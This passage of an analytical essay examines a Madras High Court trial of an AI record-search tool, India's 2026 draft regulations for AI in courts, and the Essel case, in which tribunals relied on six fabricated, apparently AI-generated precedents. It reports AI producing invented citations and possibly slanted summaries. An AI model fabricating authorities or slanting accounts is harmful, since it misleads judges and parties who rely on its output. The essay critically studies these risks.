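None of these studies had opposing lawyers check an AI draft, so the argument that their incentives will lead them to catch its errors is plausible but untested. It is also weaker than it sounds, because usually only the side hurt by an error is motivated to find it. If the draft leaves out a letter that helps CMRL, CMRL's counsel will want it put back. The joint venture's counsel must not mislead the court, but they have little reason to search for their opponent's missing evidence. If an error doesn't obviously hurt either side, neither may be motivated to find it.

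A simple calculation shows why some mistakes would probably survive. Suppose a draft contains 300 factual statements, and each has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The draft will contain six mistakes on average, and the chance that it contains none is

0.98^300 ≈ 0.002

or about 0.2 per cent. Now suppose the lawyers catch each mistake with a probability of 80 per cent. Each statement then has a 0.4 per cent chance of remaining wrong, and the chance that the final version is free of mistakes is

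0.996^300 ≈ 0.30

There would still be about a 70 per cent chance that at least one mistake reached the judge's final text. All these numbers are invented, and most such mistakes would be trivial, but a draft that both sides have approved could seem more reliable than it is. Checking also takes time. If counsel have to compare every sentence with the file, some of the work moves from the court to the parties, who pay for it.

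Disputes about slant are harder to settle because there is no correct number of sentences to give each side's complaints. Justice Viswanathan suggested that courts and arbitrators use AI more narrowly, to prepare a statement of *undisputed* facts for the parties to verify. That would leave less to argue about, but it would be less useful in a section 34 case, where the judge needs to find the evidence on the disputed points.

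Links are the best protection against unsupported statements, because the reader can check a sentence against its source in seconds. Rodriguez used them this way when a summary seemed shallow. But links don't help the reader notice a document the tool never found, and a summary can be selective even when every sentence links correctly to its source.

The log could also reveal problems with how the court or counsel phrased a question. After Merlin's poor first answer, Rodriguez wrote a much longer prompt, and the new answer impressed him. He acknowledged that he had to "bake some judgments and assumptions" into the prompt. He asked, in part, for conclusions showing how the restriction had limited the plaintiffs' free speech, which was reasonable for an experiment after he had ruled. In an undecided case, the same prompt would collect evidence for one side, and only someone who saw the prompt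 would know why the summary favoured that side. A log helps only if somebody reads it, ideally while the parties can still correct the draft.

Ending the use of AI prevents new errors but doesn't correct those already in the text, and the judge can no longer use the tool to look for them. Rodriguez suggests nearly the opposite order, in which a judge could finish a draft and then use AI to verify or question it. That would protect the judge's first view of the facts better than the Madras plan, but it would save less time because the judge would write the draft without help.

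### Whether the draft could still influence the judge

The judge still remembers what he has read after he closes the program. Psychologists call the influence of early information on later judgements "anchoring", and the effect of presenting the same facts differently "framing". A draft that began with Gammon's missed deadlines might leave a different impression from one that began with CMRL's late handover, even if both contained the same facts.

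Thomson Reuters' *Invisible judgments* describes a study of 167 American federal magistrate judges in which anchoring and framing influenced their decisions. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, cites several other experiments with similar findings, but also concludes that AI tools for bail and sentencing have had little or no effect on judges' decisions.

The two findings are compatible, because those AI tools mostly give a judge a risk score, which is easy to recognise as advice and ignore. A statement of facts is harder to ignore because the judge needs some account of what happened before he can reason about it, and the AI-assisted draft was supposed to become part of his order.

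There is some experimental evidence that AI summaries can shift opinions. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes an experiment in which 2,004 people saw mock search results on four publicly debated topics. Those who saw an AI summary reported views closer to its position than those who saw none. Any effect on Justice Anand Venkatesh would probably be smaller, because the participants were ordinary search users looking at a single page, while he would have had days of argument from two experienced legal teams, each eager to point out what the draft had missed.

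The largest trial of AI with working judges also leaves the question open. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to receive an AI assistant with specific training, the assistant with only general training, or general training alone. They estimate that a district with a typical share of specifically trained judges resolved 6.3 per cent more cases a year, and appeals fell slightly. These results are reassuring about AI in courts generally, but the judges used the assistant mainly to clarify the law and help with drafting. Appeals are also a crude measure of factual accuracy, because a litigant who does not know that a summary omitted a letter cannot appeal on that ground.

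None of these studies gave judges an AI-written account of the facts and then took the tool away. A direct test could give judges the same file and arguments, with an AI draft for some and a law clerk's draft for others, and compare their decisions. The test needs the clerk's draft because a human summary can also anchor a judge, as can a well-written submission from one of the parties. Without such a test, it is reasonable to think that an AI draft would have some influence on judges, but there is no good basis for saying that it would influence them more than a clerk's draft.

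### What an open log reveals about counsel

A log open during the hearing could reveal more than a lawyer's general plans. Suppose CMRL's counsel asked for every document in which CMRL acknowledged a late handover, and the next day asked whether the tribunal had mentioned one particular letter. The joint venture's lawyers would learn which letter worried their opponents. A "not found" reply could be just as revealing, because it might show that a party had looked for evidence on a point and found none.

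If lawyers kept such questions for manual searches, the week of testing would also be less useful, since the tool would get mostly easy questions and counsel would have less to report about how it handled difficult ones. The side with more staff could search more by hand, so the rule would probably burden the smaller legal team more.

Counsel who read the judge's own questions might reshape their arguments to suit them, which is a milder version of the problem. This already happens when a judge asks questions in open court, and it can be helpful because both sides get a chance to address what troubles him. It is fair as long as both sides can see the questions at the same time.

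Releasing the log only after judgment would be too late to help the parties correct the draft, and would still leave some risk to counsel. The losing side can appeal, and the metro batch includes several connected petitions, so one side's old searches could still be useful to the other. Because the log contains responses as well as questions, it could also expose passages from the arbitration papers to anyone with the link.

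A better arrangement would give each side a private workspace and disclose only the questions and answers that went into the draft order. Both parties would receive these with the draft, in time to object to a leading question or ask for a missing document. Counsel's other searches would remain private, as their notes and manual searches are. The public would learn less about how the lawyers used the tool, but could still see how the court used it.

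## India's draft rules for AI in courts and the Madras order

India had no national rules on AI in courts when Justice Anand Venkatesh approved the Madras trial, so he relied on the parties' consent. Just over four months later, on 3 June 2026, the Supreme Court's AI Committee published 57 draft rules, titled *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026*. The committee asked for comments by 20 June, then extended the deadline to 15 July after requests for more time.

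On 24 November, the Hindi newspaper Jagran still described the rules as a draft in a report on AI in Indian courts, and no final version appears to have come into force by early December. The Madras High Court's trial of the AI tool therefore could not have broken the rules, but the draft is the best guide to what a court would have to do to repeat the experiment.

### Scope and permitted uses

The draft rules would cover the Supreme Court, the High Courts, the courts below them, and the tribunals and statutory commissions that decide cases. They would apply to both judging and office work, such as listing cases. They probably would not cover private arbitrators, who do not answer to the Chief Justices and heads of tribunals that the draft relies on to supervise AI. Each High Court would adopt the rules on a date its Chief Justice chose.

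Regulation 19 lists eleven permitted uses, including transcription, translation and "legal research, precedent retrieval, citation verification and document summarisation". Both listed and unlisted uses need written approval in advance. The main difference is that the approving body must record its reasons when the use is unlisted.

Regulation 20 contains nine prohibitions that no authority may relax. Courts may not use AI to estimate whether an accused person will flee or reoffend, to assess a witness's credibility, or to predict how parties and their lawyers will behave. A judge may not base any outcome, including a finding of fact, on AI output alone.

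One of the nine bars any "undisclosed, opaque, or unexplainable" system from a court process that may materially affect a party's rights. A system counts as explainable only if it can explain to a layperson the reasoning, factors and weightings behind a particular output. A language model can write such an explanation, but that is also generated text and may not describe how the model reached its answer. Read strictly, the rule would keep nearly every language model out of contested cases, although regulation 19 permits AI summaries. The committee presumably meant something looser, perhaps that a tool should show its sources. The final version needs to state the intended meaning clearly, because nobody could relax the rule later.

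### Approval, checking and disclosure

In a High Court, an AI Committee of at least three judges, chaired by one with at least five years' standing, would approve AI tools. The committee would first need a Technical and Ethical Impact Assessment covering the tool's design, training data and security, the risk of hallucination, and how people would supervise it. Each court would audit its approved tools at least once a year and keep a register of them, listing each tool's supplier, permitted purpose, any conditions and audit results.

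Anyone who makes a decision with AI's help remains solely accountable for it and may not use hallucination as an excuse. They must take "reasonable care" to verify the output before using it, but a proviso lets the responsible officer skip verification for reasons recorded in writing. It is hard to think of a good reason to skip it in a contested case. The most likely reason is lack of time, but a judge who is short of time probably needs the check most.

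The draft rules would require both courts and lawyers to disclose their use of AI. A court must inform the parties "in a timely and accessible manner" when AI materially assists with work such as document analysis. The draft does not define "timely", so a court could argue that a note in the final judgment was enough. Lawyers must file a declaration whenever they use AI to prepare a document.

The definition of generative AI includes a much heavier duty that bars anyone from filing AI-generated content until a central mechanism has verified it. Taken literally, this would require a lawyer who asked a chatbot to tidy up two paragraphs of a petition to send them for verification before filing.

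The sanctions are weak by comparison. If a court breaks one of the nine prohibitions, the AI Committee can suspend the tool, and a party harmed by the breach can apply to the same court, possibly before the same judge. The draft sets no disciplinary penalty for judges, whereas breaches of Kerala's 2025 policy can lead to disciplinary action. The prohibitions cover undisclosed AI that may materially affect a party's rights, so a party harmed by it has this remedy. The draft creates no matching remedy where a judge disclosed a tool but lacked approval for it, though ordinary appeals remain open. Lawyers bear full responsibility for false AI-generated material they file, and the court may make any order against them that it thinks fit.

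### Main comments on the draft

The Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association (SCAORA), a lawyers' body, wants to remove lawyers' duty to disclose AI use. According to Bar and Bench's *SCAORA seeks removal of mandatory AI disclosure requirement for lawyers* (2026), the association argued that advocates are already personally responsible for the accuracy of every filing. This is true, and a declaration attached to nearly every document would soon convey little. The argument does not extend to the court's own duty to disclose, because if a judge uses AI privately, the parties do not know there is anything to check.

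SCAORA also questioned whether the Supreme Court has the power to make these rules. Article 145 of the Constitution lets the Court regulate its own practice and procedure, but High Courts have their own rule-making powers, and the draft does not specify its legal basis, LiveLaw reported. Letting each High Court's Chief Justice choose a starting date, instead of setting one in Delhi, reduces the problem. But a High Court that joined would still have to meet "minimum mandatory standards" set by a new Apex Body at the Supreme Court.

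SCAORA also complained of excessive bureaucracy, with some justification. The Apex Body would have five committees and a research centre, and each High Court would need its own AI Committee and secretariat. The association asked for a phased introduction and more seats for advocates.

Several groups were more worried about data. In its *Comments on the draft 'Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence'* (2026), the digital rights organisation SFLC.in called the safeguards for sensitive judicial data inadequate. The Alternative Law Forum, a lawyers' collective in Bengaluru, objected to the lack of transparency in dealings with private companies, to excessive discretion and to "unjustified presumptions". The last objection may refer to regulation 16, under which courts presume in favour of responsible AI adoption and must give written reasons for refusing or restricting a tool.

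The Forum also cited a 2024 UNESCO survey in which 44 per cent of the judges who responded used ChatGPT or similar tools for work, while only 9 per cent of judicial officers had received any training or information about AI. These figures support the draft's requirement of regular training for judges and court staff, which would be useful even if the other rules were changed or dropped.

### The invented precedents in the Essel case

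On 2 July 2026, while the consultation was still open, the Supreme Court of India dealt with a tribunal's reliance on nonexistent judgments in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026). The company Essel Infraprojects had guaranteed a borrower's debts. When the borrower defaulted on a loan, the bank asked the National Company Law Tribunal (NCLT) in Mumbai to begin insolvency proceedings against Essel.

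The NCLT agreed in August 2024, citing six judgments to support its view that Essel's guarantee had survived a series of company reorganisations. A suspended director of Essel appealed, but the appellate tribunal dismissed her appeal in September 2025 and repeated the list of six. Her senior counsel, Madhavi Divan, pointed out that the authorities were false only when the case reached the Supreme Court. The judges then checked each one themselves.

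| Judgment as the tribunal cited it | What the Supreme Court found |
|---|---|
| State Bank of India v. Shree Ram Urban Infrastructure | The citation belongs to a different case, and the quoted paragraph does not exist |
| Everest Kento Cylinders v. Union of India | Correct citation, but the paragraph does not exist |
| ICICI Bank v. Urban Infrastructure Real Estate | The citation does not exist |
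| V.S. Dempo v. Reliance Communications | The citation does not exist |
| Canara Bank v. N.G. Subbaraya Setty | Correct citation, but the paragraph does not exist |
| Sarbjit Singh v. Union Bank of India | The citation does not exist |

The two correct citations with invented paragraphs are the most worrying, because someone who looked up the case name would have found a real judgment and might not have checked further.

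The bank said in an affidavit that its lawyers had not cited the six judgments and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. The Supreme Court treated the material as AI-generated but did not identify the program.

The Court set aside both tribunals' orders and sent the bank's application back to the NCLT for a fresh decision, preferably within two weeks. It expressed no view on whether the bank should win. It also declared that a decision relying on even "an iota" of fabricated precedent is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not the fabrication affected the result. The Court said that an advocate who cites an AI-generated judgment without verifying it commits misconduct, and a judge who relies on a fake one commits a "serious lapse".

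Under this strict rule, the bank lost an order it had held for nearly two years, though by its own account it had done nothing wrong. An appeal court applying a softer rule could uphold a decision if its genuine authorities supported it. But the court would then have to guess how much each false citation had influenced the judge, and judges would have less reason to check citations. The strict rule is probably right for now, though it will waste a lot of work if a single stray citation undoes a long trial.

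The Court directed the Bar Council of India to form a committee, write guidance for lawyers and set out the disciplinary action for breaking it. It gave no similar direction about tribunal members, which is odd because the tribunal, rather than a lawyer, seems to have introduced the false material.

The draft Regulations might have exposed the error much earlier. If the NCLT had declared that it used AI for research, Essel's lawyers would have had good reason to look up the six judgments in 2024. However, the proviso that lets an officer skip verification is hard to reconcile with the Court's "zero tolerance" for unverified precedents. The Court noted that the Regulations were still under discussion, so the committee had time to remove the proviso.

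Chambers and Partners' *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts* (2026) describes a case earlier than Essel, *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao*, in which a trial court also relied on fabricated precedents. In June 2026, the High Court of Jammu & Kashmir and Ladakh ordered the judges below it to verify independently every citation, legal proposition and "factual assertion" obtained through AI before including it in an order. Kashmir Life's *Jammu Kashmir HC Warns Against Use of Unverified AI-Generated Citations* reports that they must also, where possible, copy extracts word for word instead of paraphrasing.

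### What a record-bound tool can prevent

Confining a tool to the case file removes one route to this kind of error, because nobody uses it to look for precedents. The Supreme Court's judgment mentions a British example of this approach, the AI-driven law firm Garfield Law. The regulator of solicitors in England and Wales approved the firm in 2025 after checking, among other things, that its system could not propose case law.

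But if the appellate tribunal in the Essel case had used Superlaw Courts, the record would have included the NCLT's order. Asked which authorities supported that order, the tool could have listed all six, each with a link to the right paragraph. The answer would have used only the file and cited every source correctly, yet still been full of judgments that do not exist. The appellate tribunal made the same mistake when it repeated the list.

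The same thing could happen in a section 34 case if an arbitral award, or a party's submissions, cited an invented judgment. Someone would have to consult a source outside the record to catch it. A database lookup would flag a citation that does not exist or belongs to another case. For the two correct citations, software would have to compare the quoted paragraph with the text of the real judgment. Regulation 19 permits citation verification, so a court could use a separate citation checker alongside a search tool limited to the record.

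The Supreme Court's ruling also covers only fabricated material presented "as if it were a court precedent". If an AI summary in the metro case contained an invented site report and neither side's checks caught it, the losing side would have to rely on ordinary grounds of appeal. The Jammu and Kashmir directions extend to factual assertions, but they do not bind judges in Chennai.

### The Madras order under the draft

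If the Madras High Court had already adopted the draft rules, the trial could not have gone ahead as it did. Most of the judge's plan would have been acceptable in substance, but he did not have an AI Committee's approval, and the parties' consent would not have replaced it.

| Part of the Madras plan | Rule in the draft | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Searching and summarising the record | Permitted with prior written approval (regulation 19) | Needs approval |
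| AI help in preparing a draft order | Not on the list of permitted uses (19) | Needs approval, with written reasons |
| Demonstration before both sides | Parties must receive timely notice (43) | Complies |
| The judge alone decides | AI may only assist (4 and 20) | Complies |
| Both sides check the draft order | The responsible officer takes reasonable care to verify (8) | Goes further |
| One week of use on the live case | A formal test needs documented criteria and may not feed into a decision (36) | Falls short if it counts as a formal test |
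| Open interaction log | No such duty, but AI use must not compromise confidential deliberations (20) | Goes further, and may conflict |
| Private supplier | Approval, evaluation and set contract terms (46) | Terms unknown |

The judge would not have had time to get approval, because the final hearing came only about two weeks after the demonstration. The draft rules have an expedited route that gives a decision within thirty days, but it is open only to administrative tools that use no personal data, do not affect adjudication and resemble one already approved. A tool that helps a judge read evidence would need the full assessment, which has no deadline. The Chief Justice could relax the ordinary requirements for one court or one tool by giving written reasons, but could not relax the nine prohibitions.

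The delay would have had some benefit, because an AI Committee would have had to consider the tool's risk of error, which nobody is known to have measured in Madras. Still, a process designed for software used in hundreds of courts is burdensome for one judge and two willing parties. A shorter process for testing a tool in a single case, available only when both sides agree, would let courts learn about the tool before they spend much money.

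#### Testing on a live case

Under the draft rules, formal tests would take place in an isolated environment, with written criteria such as accuracy, reliability and security, and their outputs could not be used in any real decision. The Madras plan combined the trial with a real case, since the tool that counsel tested was also to help with the draft order.

Formal testing is optional under the draft, so the AI Committee could have approved the tool without it. But separating testing from live use is a good idea. A court could first run the tool on a finished case, where the judge and lawyers already know which documents mattered, as Rodriguez did in Texas. If the tool missed one of them, the mistake would not affect anyone's rights.

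#### The draft order

Using AI to help write an order resembles the permitted uses less closely than search does. The draft Regulations treat a "finding of fact" as a judicial outcome, which a judge may not reach from AI output alone. Much of a statement of facts is undisputed and raises no difficulty. But if the AI-assisted text described a letter as a complaint about late handover, and the parties disagreed about what the letter meant, that description would be close to a finding of fact. The judge would have to read the letter himself. Under the order's plan, both sides would check the text, which makes it more likely that someone would point this out.

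The order and the draft Regulations both leave decisions to judges, as did the judges who spoke publicly about AI in 2026. Justice Viswanathan told an arbitration event in September that AI can assist judges and arbitrators but that they cannot delegate reasoning, judgments or awards to it, Bar and Bench reported. Justice Anand Venkatesh's rule was stricter than Justice Viswanathan's position or the draft Regulations, since he would have stopped relying on AI once the draft order went out. The Regulations would let a judge keep using an approved tool while writing the reasons.

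#### The open log

The draft does not require courts to publish the questions they put to an AI tool. The nearest equivalent is the register of approved tools, which may go online subject to privacy and security limits. A register would have named the maker of Superlaw Courts, which press reports of the order did not, and listed any known incidents. It would not have shown that the judge asked a leading question. A published log of the questions would have shown this, though it might not have named the maker.

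The log might have been illegal under the draft. Regulation 20 forbids using AI in any way that "may compromise the confidentiality of judicial deliberations", and a judge's questions to a search tool reveal something about his thinking. The better reading seems to be that the rule exists to protect judges from outsiders, so a judge sitting alone can disclose his own questions. But the draft does not contain this exception, and nobody could relax this rule either. The final version should expressly allow voluntary disclosure, or a cautious judge will decide it is safer not to disclose his questions.

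### Who should supply AI to the courts

The government's Legal Research Analysis Assistant, still in pilot testing in July 2026, deals with the law rather than a case file, so it has to handle the problem that the NCLT failed to handle. The six citations in the Essel case would be a good first test. A useful assistant should report that three of them do not exist, identify the case that a fourth belongs to, and find that the other two judgments do not contain the paragraphs quoted from them.

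The third phase of eCourts, the government's programme to computerise the courts, funds such work. It sets aside 53.57 crore rupees for future technology, which covers both AI and blockchain. The Week's *Supreme Court extends consultation on AI rules for courts* (2026) also gives this figure, which is less than one per cent of the phase's total of 7,210 crore. The bank guarantees in the metro dispute came to more than three times the amount for future technology.

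Part of the programme may also conflict with the draft. According to the SCC Online commentary, the planned uses of AI include software to help parties predict the outcome of their case. Regulation 16 of the draft would bar courts from deploying AI for "dispute-outcome prediction".

In November 2026, Justice Pratibha Singh, who had rejected ChatGPT's answer as evidence in the Louboutin trademark case, argued for dedicated court platforms. Control over case papers is probably the best reason for having them. DAKSH, a Bengaluru research group that studies the courts, urged caution in *AI for Justice* (2026) about sharing court data with outsiders who "do not operate under the same ethical mandates". Pratap and Nath reported in *Where can AI tools be put to use in legal field* (2026) that Alpesh Y. Kogje, Chief Justice of the Madhya Pradesh High Court, named privacy breaches and fabricated precedents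 among the risks of court AI. He still thought AI could help with the backlog of cases.

A dedicated platform would also let judges in different courts report the same faults to one team. High Courts would share what went wrong through the draft's incident database, which would work best if many of them used the same software.

The main argument for private tools is speed. SUPACE was still experimental almost five years after its launch. A judge in Chennai could see Superlaw Courts working in January 2026 and plan to use it the following month. Companies also have to keep improving their products to keep their customers. Public ownership does not make software accurate, and a court that has spent years building its own tool may be slow to admit that a rival is better.

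However, private suppliers can have conflicts of interest. Superlaw advertises a platform for litigators, companies and law firms, some of whom may appear before judges who use its court product. The company would then hold the judge's searches while one side's lawyers were its paying customers. The draft requires courts to evaluate a supplier's technical ability, legal compliance, ethics, data security and finances, but does not expressly require them to consider its other clients.

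A government platform would not be neutral in every case either. The central government owns half of CMRL and runs the National Informatics Centre, so if the agency had hosted the metro papers, the joint venture could reasonably have asked who could read the judge's questions. The draft's strict rules on private suppliers would not apply to the agency, although a separate rule on sending sensitive data outside the court's control might. Under the draft, the Apex Body would also have the power to approve tools, and two of its own committees would develop them, so it could end up approving its own work.

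In a sensible arrangement, the court would own or directly control the computers, access records and documents, and could run whichever software, public or private, did best on a common test. Singapore's work with Harvey shows that a judiciary can develop a tool with a private company. The draft allows for something similar, since it requires courts to own the tools developed with their data or resources, or at least to hold a perpetual free licence to them.

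### Custody of the metro papers

The draft defines sensitive judicial data so broadly that almost any case file would qualify. The definition includes information that identifies parties, witnesses or lawyers, and any material processed for a case if its unauthorised disclosure may cause harm. It clearly covers a construction arbitration with named witnesses and internal cost figures.

Under the draft, such data may leave the court's control only with written authorisation. The contract must require the supplier to run the tool on the court's premises or in a "sovereign cloud", which the draft does not define but which usually means a data centre under Indian control and law. The supplier may not use court data for anything outside the engagement, or retrain a model on it without the AI Committee's written approval. It must report breaches without delay and let the court inspect the system.

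A startup whose software sends excerpts to a larger company's language model would find these terms hard to meet. It would have to move to a model it could run inside the permitted environment, which might be less capable, or get authorisation to send the excerpts out. The draft restricts the use of court data to change a model, but does not expressly require fresh approval when the supplier replaces one model with another.

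Section 42A of the Arbitration and Conciliation Act requires the parties, the arbitrators and any arbitral institution to keep arbitration proceedings confidential, but it does not mention software suppliers. Superlaw would not have owed the parties that duty unless a contract or court order imposed it. Consent to the trial of the tool may have covered uploading the arbitration papers, but the published passages do not show whether the lawyers discussed this.

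The Hindu reported that the judge chose Superlaw Courts, but almost nothing else is known about how the court came to use it. The reports by Bar and Bench and Sourav mention no tender, competing product, security review or price, and do not identify who would have paid. A free trial is the most likely explanation, because it would have needed no budget and a startup had much to gain from it. Superlaw later claimed that the Madras High Court had "validated" its platform, which shows how valuable even an unpaid trial can be to a supplier. The draft rules would also cover free services, because their approval requirement does not depend on payment.

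The location of the computers is equally unclear. The "sealed record room" in the note describes how the tool keeps cases separate, which a supplier could do on a server in the High Court, in a rented Indian data centre or abroad. No published passage states how long the company could keep the papers, whether it could train a model on them, or whether it had to delete them when the case ended.
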